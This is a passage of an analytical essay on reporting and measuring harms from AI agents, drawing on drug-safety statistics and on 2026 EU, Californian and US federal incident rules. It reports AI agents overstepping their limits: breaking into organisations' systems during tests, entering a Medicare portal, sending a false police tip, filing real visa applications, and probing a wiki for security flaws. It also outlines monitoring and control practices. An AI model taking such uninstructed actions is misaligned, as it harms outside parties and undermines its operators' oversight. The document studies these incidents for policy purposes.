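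GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) notes that Californian officials said the breach fell below the reporting threshold in the state's AI law, SB 53. The breach had not killed or injured anyone. Yet in November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over it, calling it "entirely foreseeable". The suit relies on California's general law against unfair business practices, Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. OpenAI itself had asked in August for SB 53 to be made stricter by requiring monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

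European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, had both told them about the incidents before they became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The AI Office later judged the information insufficient and opened an investigation. So far the investigation has consisted of requests for information, and the office has not found any infringement.

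Lawyers disagree on whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Fischer and Presta think the legal definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Whether the duty applies before release is also disputed, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. A Commission official told reporters that the exemption ends once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. No court has ruled on that reading. If one rejects it, a developer could test a model for months and cause damage outside the company without having to report it to the AI Office.

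The other breach took longer to come to light. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government about a month later, in September, by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of finishing its internal investigation first. The whole delay was 84 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga.

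OpenAI did not know for roughly the first 54 of those 84 days. With a 15-day deadline running from then, Australia would have heard after about 69 days, and with a 72-hour deadline, after about 57. But the EU and Californian rules would have required a report to their own authorities, not to the agency whose portal the agent had entered.

The same pattern appeared at Anthropic, where a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic detected it 72 days later and notified the police in early October. Hoefer argues that the event, its detection and the notice to those affected have separate timelines. The laws in the table mostly regulate the time between detection and notice. For the bookkeeping agent, 345 days pass between the first wrong entry and the auditor's discovery. The authorities would receive the report by day 348 under a 72-hour deadline and by day 360 under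 a 15-day deadline, a difference of 12 days in a delay of almost a year.

### What the federal agencies advise

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. The agencies call advanced AI "super intelligence", which is the administration's term.

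The document defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's ability to oversee it. A *near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Neither definition requires damage, so the visa form case that Hoefer describes would probably count. In May and August, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form found the real one on a US State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications. The department processed none of them.

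"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker induced. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that if a stranger hides a command in an email and the agent obeys it, the agencies treat the act as instructed. Separating agents that misbehave on their own from agents that someone tricked helps investigators find the cause, but the difference matters less to a bank that has lost money.

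The practices follow an incident from preparation to reporting:

- **Prepare:** give agents only the access they need, and assume that they will find any gap in the controls.
- **Detect:** monitor the model, its software and the network, and keep agents away from the monitoring records.
- **Respond:** preserve the model, the test environment and the logs, and shut down the affected agents.
- **Recover:** restart only after checking that the stronger controls would have caught the incident.
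- **Report:** tell the affected parties, meet any legal duties, and voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA.

The agencies also advise companies to inform the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

The agencies' advice to tell affected parties goes further than the laws do, but the Mitiga co-founder complains that the agencies wrote for developers and left out how victims should prepare. By his count, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in the question, but his complaint is fair when harm is delayed. An affected company may learn of an agent's visit only months later, so it needs advice on how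 long to keep its access logs.

The bookkeeping error would probably not count as a control incident. The agent booked the invoices badly, but the company had told it to book them, and it crossed no boundary. An unauthorised payment would count, because the agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as an example. NIST may cover ordinary errors later. It is considering an addition to its main incident guidance for misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

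### Harm without a single event

None of these rules has a trigger designed for harm that accumulates. California's law is the clearest example. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in "a single incident" of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Suppose a popular bookkeeping agent made accounting errors that cost 10,000 small companies $150,000 each over a year. The losses would total $1.5 billion, but no company would have to report any of them under that definition.

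The EU's wording is more open, because "serious harm to property" is not tied to a fixed sum and the link to the AI system may be indirect. A large enough loss from a slow error could qualify. But bookkeeping is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 73 would not apply. Article 55 might apply if the model's developer heard about the loss and traced it to the model, but the small company that suffered the loss has no duty to tell anyone.

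*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft guidelines for Article 73 have a related weakness, because they assume one system, one occurrence and a simple line from cause to effect. It gives the example of German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without any agreement between the owners. None of the price changes was an incident by itself, and no single algorithm was responsible for the overall rise. The paper proposes that the guidelines recognise harm from interactions between systems and from repeated occurrences. That would remove a legal excuse for not reporting, but someone would still have to add up the occurrences.

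A case on a German website came close to testing the EU rules on gradual build-up. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a wiki that software developers edit, to store results and leave hints for later agents. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. This averages about 277 edits a day and fewer than five per agent. Hardly any single edit would have looked worth reporting, although some agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site.

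OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report on the case. A spokesman confirmed this in September but would not say when it was sent, so it isn't clear whether the company reported the build-up on its own initiative or in response to the researchers. Outsiders could count the edits because they were public, but they have no way to count wrong entries in 10,000 private sets of accounts.

Drug regulators get around this by letting the person who notices the harm report it directly. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels that the EU has opened for complaints about AI. The first lets individuals and organisations complain about an AI system, though not about a general-purpose model's obligations, and they must identify themselves. The second lets insiders report anonymously. The third lets businesses that build on someone else's model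 complain about its developer. The first and third are for suspected violations of the AI Act. A patient who reports jaundice to a drug regulator doesn't have to allege that the manufacturer broke the law, and the auditor who finds a year of wrong entries has no reason to suspect a violation.

A workable rule for slow harm could require a developer to report whenever it learns of, say, 20 similar errors within 12 months, however small each one is. The monitoring plans that Article 72 of the AI Act requires could supply these counts, but only for high-risk systems. California comes closest to requiring reports on a regular schedule. Its large developers must send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state every three months, but these assessments concern catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models.

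### Near misses, safe harbours and too many reports

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reviewed the state and EU rules after the breaches of 2026. It observes that the public learned of these incidents only through independent researchers, government testers, the breached companies and the developers' own announcements. Its brief has seven recommendations for lawmakers:

1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.
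2. Include incidents during training, testing and use inside the company.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an action to the agent that took it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, so that companies report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do, and share the lessons across the industry.

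The second recommendation would settle whether a breach during testing counts. For delayed harm, the fourth and fifth matter more. Under the federal practices, companies are asked to preserve the evidence needed to investigate an incident. But logs may be deleted before a delayed harm is discovered, so a legal minimum for stored data would have to apply before anything goes wrong.

Reporting near misses may help most with delay, because they can be visible long before any harm is. If a programmer reviewing the web shop's code in March had spotted the faulty check and corrected it, the shop would have had a near miss to report on the first day. Twenty such reports from different shops would reveal the weakness in the coding agent months before an attacker found it in a shop where nobody had reviewed the code. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025),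 which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, includes near misses in its definition of an AI incident, but notes that no agreed definition existed as of July 2025. Near-miss reporting fails where nobody checks the agent's work, as at the bookkeeping company.

Companies have good reasons not to disclose near misses. Hoefer notes that a prosecutor or an opposing lawyer can learn from a candid report what the company knew and when. OpenAI published a long technical report on the Hugging Face breach in August, and California sued in November. Whatever part the report played in the suit, companies that saw this happen have a reason to publish less. A safe harbour would reduce the legal risk of reporting, but it would also let some careless companies escape punishment. Gailmard and colleagues propose an exception for wilful negligence, which would let fewer of them escape,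 although regulators would have to prove that the negligence was wilful.

The main objection to wider duties is that the regulator would receive more poor reports than it could handle. Gailmard and colleagues argue this from experience in other high-risk fields, and so want the compulsory list to start short. Suppose an agency can read 5,000 reports a year and receives exactly that many, of which 50 reveal a real problem. A broader duty triples the useful reports to 150 but raises the total to 100,000. If staff still read 5,000, chosen at random, they can expect to find seven or eight of the useful ones instead of 50. Requiring reports of near misses would make the problem worse, since programmers correct flaws in an agent's code every day.

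The arithmetic is right for reports that someone has to read one by one, but it matters much less for reports that a computer can count, as it can with coded drug reports. Lawmakers could keep the urgent deadlines and full narratives for severe events, and ask developers for quarterly totals of lesser errors and near misses by type and model version. Staff would read individual cases only where a total looked unusual. The totals would still include only errors that somebody noticed and reported to the developer.

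## Underreporting and missing denominators

The number of reports that reach a regulator in a year is the product of three quantities:

*reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability*

The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure, and the reporting probability is the share of harms that people report. Suppose an AI agent does a million bookkeeping jobs in a year, one job in 5,000 causes harm, and people report 15% of the harms. There would be 200 harms and 30 reports that year.

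The next year, 60 reports arrive. Customers may have given the agent twice as many jobs, the agent may have caused harm twice as often, or people may have reported 30% of the harms instead of 15%. The agent may even have become safer. If it did three million jobs and caused harm in one of every 10,000, there were 300 harms, and if people reported a fifth of them, that would also produce 60 reports.

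Reports alone can't show how often an AI agent causes harm, because the number of reports also depends on how much the agent is used and how likely people are to report harm. Drug regulators have the same problem. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor antidepressants* notes that the FDA's database has no reliable count of how many people took each medicine, so researchers can't use it to calculate how often a reaction occurs. To calculate that rate, they need to get exposure and the probability of reporting from other sources.

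### How much goes unreported

The standard estimate of the probability that an adverse drug reaction is reported comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006). Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached the reporting system. Across the 43 estimates from these studies, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%.

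At the median underreporting rate, each report represents about 17 reactions. At a rate of 82%, it represents between five and six, and at 98%, it represents 50. If the same range applied to the bookkeeping agent, its 30 reports could represent anywhere from 167 to 1,500 harms.

Serious reactions are reported only somewhat more often. In general practice, the median underreporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it was still 95% for serious ones. Even toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away, can go unreported. Canada's national programme received reports of 4% of the country's 674 episodes over six years, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. The same review cites an Australian hospital where 72% of 81 severe skin reactions had been reported.

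*Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017), a study of the FDA's database, found an even wider spread. It compared the number of reports with the number of reactions expected from prescribing data and known rates. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the FDA had received reports of between 0.01% and 44% of the expected events, depending on the event. If two statin reactions each produced 44 reports, there might be 100 cases of one and 440,000 of the other. Some biological medicines came out above 100%, which is impossible for a true reporting rate, so either the expected numbers for those drugs must be too low or the reports must include duplicates or reactions wrongly blamed on the drug.

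So no single multiplier can correct the report counts for underreporting. All these percentages also leave out reactions that the intensive search missed. Researchers who follow patients until they leave hospital won't find a cancer that appears ten years later, so underreporting of delayed harms is probably worse than the published figures suggest.

### Product age and publicity

The reporting probability also changes over time. *Adverse event reporting patterns of newly approved drugs in the USA* (Chhabra, Chen and Weiss) describes the *Weber effect*, in which reports about a new drug increase for two years, peak at the end of the second, and then decline. One explanation is that doctors watch a new drug closely and lose interest once it is familiar. If so, a harm that takes three years to appear would be less likely to be reported than one that appears sooner.

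The evidence for this pattern is mixed. Hoffman and colleagues examined 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010 and found little sign of it, as summarised in Reactions Weekly's *Little evidence of Weber effect in US FAERS* (2014). In *Diverging Safety Signals*, a European study of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, only nusinersen followed the pattern. Reports for nusinersen may have later declined because some patients switched to another drug, which would reduce exposure even if willingness to report stayed the same.

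Publicity has a much clearer effect on reporting. In 2017, New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the side effect reports that followed. These averaged six a month before any media coverage, about 26 a month while newspapers covered patients' complaints, and 79 a month while television did. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television items mentioned, rose from fewer than one a month to 24. After the coverage ended, reports fell back to roughly their earlier level.

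A change in exposure can hardly explain the jump, because the switch was compulsory and already complete. The regulator maintained that the versions were pharmaceutically identical, and MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the *nocebo effect*, in which people who expect side effects begin to feel them. If they are right, the broadcasts increased the harm as well as the reporting. But the data can't separate new symptoms from old ones that patients hadn't thought to report. In France, reports of rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, more than doubled after a warning in 2001. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* suggests that such increases may come from doctors learning what to look for.

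A television item about bookkeeping agents would prompt thousands of business owners to check their accounts. They would find real errors that had been there for months, and they would blame the agent for some that their own staff had made. Error reports would multiply within weeks even if the agent hadn't changed. Bad publicity about a drug can also cause symptoms through patients' expectations (the nocebo effect), but publicity about an agent wouldn't create errors in the accounts.

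### Why long delays lower reporting further

García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 studies of why professionals don't report. The most common reasons were not knowing what to report (86% of the studies) and lack of time or interest (85%). Other reasons were reluctance to report a mere suspicion (45%), the belief that it is nearly impossible to be certain a drug was responsible (34%), and not having enough information about the patient (20%).

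The review did not rank reactions by latency, but the last three reasons should all matter more the longer a reaction takes to appear. If a rash appears on the second day of treatment, the drug is the obvious explanation. If a reaction appears after five years, the patient has taken other medicines, may have changed doctors, and may not remember the name of the first drug.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of filters that a case must pass to enter a public AI incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, keep a record of it and disclose it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Each filter removes some of the cases that passed the one before, so the losses compound.

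Two examples with invented percentages show how much reporting rates could differ between harms. When an agent deletes a company's database, the company notices in 95% of cases, blames the agent in 90% of those, still has the records in 90% of those, and reports the deletion in 50% of those, so about 38% of deletions get reported. When an agent misfiles purchases, the company notices in 60% of cases, suspects the agent in 20% of those, still has the records in 30% of those, and reports the error in 30% of those, so about 1% of errors get reported. If the two harms were equally common, the reports would make deletions look about 36 times as frequent.

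### Estimating what two sources missed

The overlap between two separate searches for the same harms gives an estimate of how many harms both missed. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count fish. They tag and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch has tags. Epidemiologists also use it to correct counts of disease.

Suppose users of an agent report 40 harms, a review of its logs finds 60, and 12 harms appear in both sets. The log review found 12 of the 40 harms that users reported, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all harms, the total is 60 / 0.3 = 200. The two searches together found 40 + 60 − 12 = 88 different harms, which leaves about 112 that both missed.

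With only 12 harms in the overlap, chance has a large effect on the estimate. A standard approximation, with a small correction for low counts, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 120 to 265. Missed matches also inflate the estimate. If four of the 12 shared cases lack the dates or version numbers needed to recognise them as the same event, the overlap falls to eight and the estimate rises to 300.

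The bigger problem is the assumption that harms reported by users are no more likely than other harms to appear in the logs. In practice, a conspicuous failure such as a deleted database tends to appear in both user reports and logs. The table shows an invented case that would produce the same figures of 40, 60 and 12.

| | Conspicuous harms | Quiet harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 40 | 400 | 440 |
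| Users report | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Log review finds | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Both find | 10 | 2 | 12 |

The true total is 440, but the formula still gives 200, because most of the overlap comes from a small group of harms that are easy to find. An analyst who knew which harms belonged in which column could apply the formula to each column separately, getting 20 × 20 / 10 = 40 and 20 × 40 / 2 = 400, which add up to 440. But the 400 depends on only two shared cases, and it would be 800 with one or 267 with three.

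If the reviewers skip jobs that users have already complained about, the estimate is instead too high, because the overlap is artificially small.

No version of the method can count harms that cannot appear in either source. In the invented web shop, the coding agent's log shows a finished task and passing tests, and no user has complained because nobody has found the hole yet. Adding a thousand such shops to the table would not change the 40, the 60 or the 12. Some of these harms would become visible later, so an analyst could repeat the estimate for the same month's work after one year and again after two, if the logs still existed. An estimate that kept growing would suggest harms that are slow to appear, though the damage might already be done by then.

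### News records against compulsory reports

Most public records of AI incidents come from the news. For self-driving cars, we can check how well those records track what happened, because every company that tests such cars on California's public roads must report each collision to the state within ten days and its total mileage once a year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares those collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. The paper gives the period covered as 85 months, but its stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

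The news-based database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Because news coverage often runs late, Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The strongest correlation, at a shift of two months, was 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

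They then sorted the months in each series into six phases, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion", using the same rules for both. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062.

Incident counts based on news coverage can be misleading. In October 2023, Cruise suspended its robotaxis after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions, which had averaged six to eight a month, fell to almost none. But in the news-based series, incidents rose in the six months after the suspension, although the rise could have been due to chance. Abraham and colleagues attributed it to the surge in coverage.

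The comparison is too harsh, because the news series isn't limited to California or to collisions. It includes, for example, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driving software, so even a perfect news archive with that scope would not match a register of Californian crashes. The mileage figures are more useful in principle. From December 2020 to November 2024, news incidents per million miles drifted downwards while the raw count stayed flat, which would fit a growing fleet of gradually safer cars. But neither trend was statistically significant.

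Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics from news records are not enough and that experts who know the industry should judge the phase. They show that a reader of the incident reports can identify Waymo's arrival, Cruise's expansion and Cruise's exit. That is plausible, but they read the reports themselves after comparing the two series, so this doesn't show how a panel without the collision data would have done.

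This result is discouraging for AI agents. A news-based record failed to track the monthly number of car crashes, even though crashes are sudden, public and easy to date. A slow bookkeeping error has none of these advantages. Collections such as the Agent Incident Registry can show that a kind of failure has occurred and how it happened, but a rise or fall in the number of recorded incidents is weak evidence about whether agents are becoming more dangerous. The number might well rise after a developer withdrew a faulty agent, if the withdrawal received heavy coverage.

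### Estimating trends from poor data

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to draw limited conclusions anyway. An analyst first writes a *monitoring question* with four parts, which they call SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to be counted, and the timeframe. For the bookkeeping agent, the question might be how many small companies (subject) that let an agent enter their invoices (opportunity) have to correct their accounts because of its errors (risk event) each financial year (timeframe).

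The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Mengesha and colleagues grade the evidence in four tiers:

1. Direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
2. An estimate pieced together from partial sources, with incident databases as a lower limit for harm.
3. A range supplied by experts.
4. No estimate. The analyst abstains if the experts can't agree or if their range spans more than a factor of 100.

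We can be only as confident in the result as we are in the weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure. If harm grows faster than exposure, harm per use is rising. Together, the two trends give one of four trajectories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

A question is *unclassifiable* if the trend is too small or too uncertain to judge. Mengesha and colleagues treat this as a valid finding. They reach it for two of their examples, cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and failed attacks go unreported.

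Underreporting distorts a comparison between two periods less than it distorts the totals, as long as the share of harms reported stays the same. If people report 6% of harms in both years, each total is far too low, but the ratio between the years is correct. However, publicity raised the New Zealand reports more than tenfold within a year, so the assumption of a stable share needs checking every time.

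Delays in discovering harms also distort the estimated harm rate. Suppose an agent does one million jobs in 2026 and four million in 2027, harms one customer in every 10,000 jobs, and each harm is discovered a year later. The 100 harms discovered in 2027 come from the 2026 jobs. Dividing them by the four million jobs done in 2027 gives a rate of one in 40,000, which makes the agent look four times safer than it is. The faster the agent's use grows, the larger this error becomes. Analysts can avoid it only by counting each harm in the year the agent caused it and waiting for late discoveries before they estimate the latest year's rate.

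### Chatbots and self-harm

The most complete worked example is about how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when users in the United States sought support. It compares 2024 with 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues first used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for matching entries and estimate how many harms each one described. They found two entries describing two harms for 2024, and 12 entries describing an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms for 2025. Nearly all of the increase in harms comes from two composite entries. One covers a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covers an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. Only six of the 12 entries describe individual people.

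A second database, the OECD's, had one case with one harm for 2024 and three cases with four harms for 2025, after the team removed duplicates and composite entries. So one source suggests a rise of at least 5,000-fold and the other a rise from one harm to four. Neither is good evidence of the actual trend, and a graph of the first source's numbers would be alarming but meaningless.

For their main estimate, Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published figure that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied it to an estimate of all weekly chatbot users in the United States, which rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. The December 2025 figure looks high, since it is about 70% of the population. They arrived at roughly 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

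OpenAI had also published test results on how often its models responded badly to difficult conversations of this kind. From these, the team inferred that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell to a little over half its earlier level. (The paper prints this fraction upside down, as 3/1.7.)

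The classification is therefore "mitigating", with medium confidence. When the team allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm figures and 1.5 in the exposure figures, "mitigating" had a probability of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%.

Even that may be generous, because the team calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses. Dividing harm by exposure therefore largely cancels out the number of conversations, leaving an average of OpenAI's own test results applied to every other company's chatbot. OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, which made the extrapolation weaker. The trend for teenagers and companion apps, which feature in many of the known deaths, could have differed from the average. A bad response is also not the same as an injury, and nobody knows how many of the 4 million conversations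 contributed to an injury, or how long afterwards it occurred.

Still, the estimate is far more informative than the incident counts. It could be made only because one company had released a percentage and some test results. As of May 2026, Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini.

### Denominators that developers hold

When no one publishes exposure figures, researchers look for a substitute. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* used the weight of drug powder that manufacturers shipped, because it had no patient numbers. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to use the popularity of software on GitHub. A developer that runs an AI agent on its own servers can usually count exposure directly.

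Comparing how often agents cause harm requires knowing their hours of operation and permissions as well as their number of tasks. An agent that works for eight hours has more chances to do damage than one that answers a single email. Permissions can change which agent looks worse. Suppose agent A completes ten million tasks and receives 50 reports of wrong payments, while agent B completes one million and receives 20. A has five reports per million tasks and B has 20, so B looks worse. But if A was allowed to make payments in only 200,000 of its tasks and B in 800,000, A has 250 reports per million tasks that allowed payments, and B has 25.

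If developers published monthly totals of tasks and hours for each release, broken down by a few broad permissions, outsiders could calculate report rates and compare one release with the next. If they also knew how often human bookkeepers make errors, they could work out how many errors to expect by chance, as drug regulators do with liver injuries. They could match a harm discovered in January to the amount of work the agent did the previous February. The rates would still be too low by an unknown amount, because publishing these totals would not increase reporting. Capture-recapture could help estimate how many harms go unreported, but it also needs the developers' logs.

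Companies may object that such totals reveal their sales, but rounding the figures or giving them to a regulator in confidence would reduce that problem. Agreeing on what counts as a task would be harder. If one developer records a month's invoices as one task and another records each of 100 invoices separately, the second will appear to have a hundredth of the error rate. Other companies also hold some of the numbers. The customer may decide which permissions an agent gets, and when people run a freely downloadable model on their own machines, its developer doesn't see the use at all. Without any of these counts, analysts can still use disproportionality analysis, which compares the mix of harms in one product's reports with the mix in all the others.

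## Disproportionality analysis: finding signals in reports

Suppose an AI agent sometimes changes records it wasn't asked to change. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens without usage figures. But if the agent does it more than its competitors do, complaints about altered data should make up a larger share of its reports than of theirs. Drug regulators search their databases for this kind of imbalance, one combination of medicine and reaction at a time.

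The table divides up 8,000 invented reports about agents. Agent A has 400 of them, and 12 of those are about silent data alteration.

| | Silent data alteration | All other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | a = 12 | b = 388 | 400 |
| All other agents | c = 40 | d = 7,560 | 7,600 |
| Total | 52 | 7,948 | 8,000 |

### Four measures of the same excess

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) compares two shares. Silent data alteration accounts for 3% of Agent A's reports and 0.53% of the reports on other agents:

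*PRR = (a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d)) = (12 / 400) / (40 / 7,600) = 5.7*

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) compares odds instead, dividing the reports of this harm by the reports of all other harms:

*ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (12 / 388) / (40 / 7,560) = 5.8*

The two ratios are almost equal as long as the harm is a small part of everyone's reports.

The *information component* (IC) starts from an expected count. Agent A has 5% of all the reports in the database. If the agent had nothing to do with the harm, it should also have about 5% of the 52 reports of data alteration, which is 2.6. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of the observed count divided by the expected count, so it is 0 when the two are equal, 1 when there are twice as many reports as expected, and 2 when there are four times as many. Analysts often add 0.5 to both counts first, as in *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes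 medicines:

*IC = log₂((12 + 0.5) / (2.6 + 0.5)) = 2.0*

Adding 0.5 to the observed and expected counts matters most when they are small. One report against an expected 0.1 is ten times the expected number, and so are 100 reports against an expected 10, but a single mistaken customer could produce the first result. The addition lowers the first ratio to 2.5 but the second only to 9.6. In Bayesian terms, the analyst starts by assuming that the ratio is probably near 1 and gives that assumption a small fixed weight, so it matters less as reports accumulate.

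The *empirical Bayes geometric mean* (EBGM) uses the same idea but takes its starting assumption from the database. Its algorithm, the Multi-item Gamma-Poisson Shrinker, calculates the ratio of observed to expected reports for every pair of product and harm, and estimates how widely the true ratios vary. If most true ratios are close to 1, an extreme ratio based on two reports is probably noise, so the algorithm pulls it strongly towards 1. The EBGM is the geometric mean of the ratios that remain plausible for the pair. The table alone isn't enough to calculate Agent A's EBGM, because it depends on all the other pairs.

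Some researchers require the methods to agree. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders*, for example, labels a signal "high-confidence" if it passes all four tests. Requiring agreement helps protect against false signals from small counts, since the Bayesian measures are more conservative. But all four methods use the same reports, so if those reports are biased, all four results will be too.

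### Thresholds and false alarms

The best-known thresholds come from *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001), which required at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far a table departs from what the totals alone would predict, and chance produces a value of 4 or more in slightly under 5% of tables. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual thresholds for the other measures.

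| Measure | Agent A | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | 5.7, with a chi-squared of 32 | At least 3 reports, PRR of at least 2, chi-squared of at least 4 |
| ROR | 5.8 (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 11.2) | At least 3 reports, lower end of the interval above 1 |
| IC | 2.0 (lower limit 1.0) | Lower limit above 0 |
| EBGM | Depends on the rest of the database | Lower end of the 90% interval at least 2 |

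Agent A easily meets the Evans thresholds. With 388 reports of other harms, it needed only six reports of data alteration to do so.

Evans and his co-authors tried the method on British Yellow Card reports from 1996 to 1998, using the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports. It flagged 481 combinations of drug and reaction. Of these, 70% were already known reactions, 13% were probably effects of the patient's illness, and 17%, or about 80 combinations, needed further evaluation. The 70% shows that the method can find real reactions, but it is weaker evidence that the method finds unknown ones, because doctors report known reactions more readily.

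The choice of threshold affects performance much more than the choice of measure, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017). Low thresholds overwhelm staff with false alarms, and high ones delay or miss real signals. The guideline recommends limiting false alarms by requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio, because a drug may raise the risk of a real adverse reaction only modestly. If an agent made a common accounting error 1.5 times as often as its competitors, the PRR might stay below 2 however many reports arrived. A threshold that requires only the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 1 would eventually detect the error.

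Testing many pairs of agents and harms also creates false alarms. A database with 200 agents and 100 kinds of harm has 20,000 pairs. If every pair had enough reports to test and no agent was worse than any other, a test with a 2.5% false-positive rate would still flag about 500 pairs. Cutroneo and her co-authors cite a systematic review which found that most of 92 drug safety studies did not deal with this problem adequately. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics, adds a standard correction to the Evans thresholds. The correction is meant to keep the expected share of chance findings among the flagged pairs below 5%, but it can't remove findings caused by biased reporting.

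### Why a high ratio is not a high risk

The PRR compares the mix of complaints, which can change even when the risk doesn't. A newspaper would therefore be wrong to report that Agent A is "5.7 times more likely to alter your data".

An agent's PRR for data alteration can rise when the agent becomes safer and stay the same when it becomes more dangerous. Suppose the developer fixes most of Agent A's other faults, so that reports of other harms fall from 388 to 88. The agent alters data as often as before, but these reports now make up 12% of its total, and the PRR rises to 22.8. If a bad update instead makes every kind of harm twice as common, Agent A gets 24 reports of data alteration and 776 of other harms, and the PRR is still 5.7.

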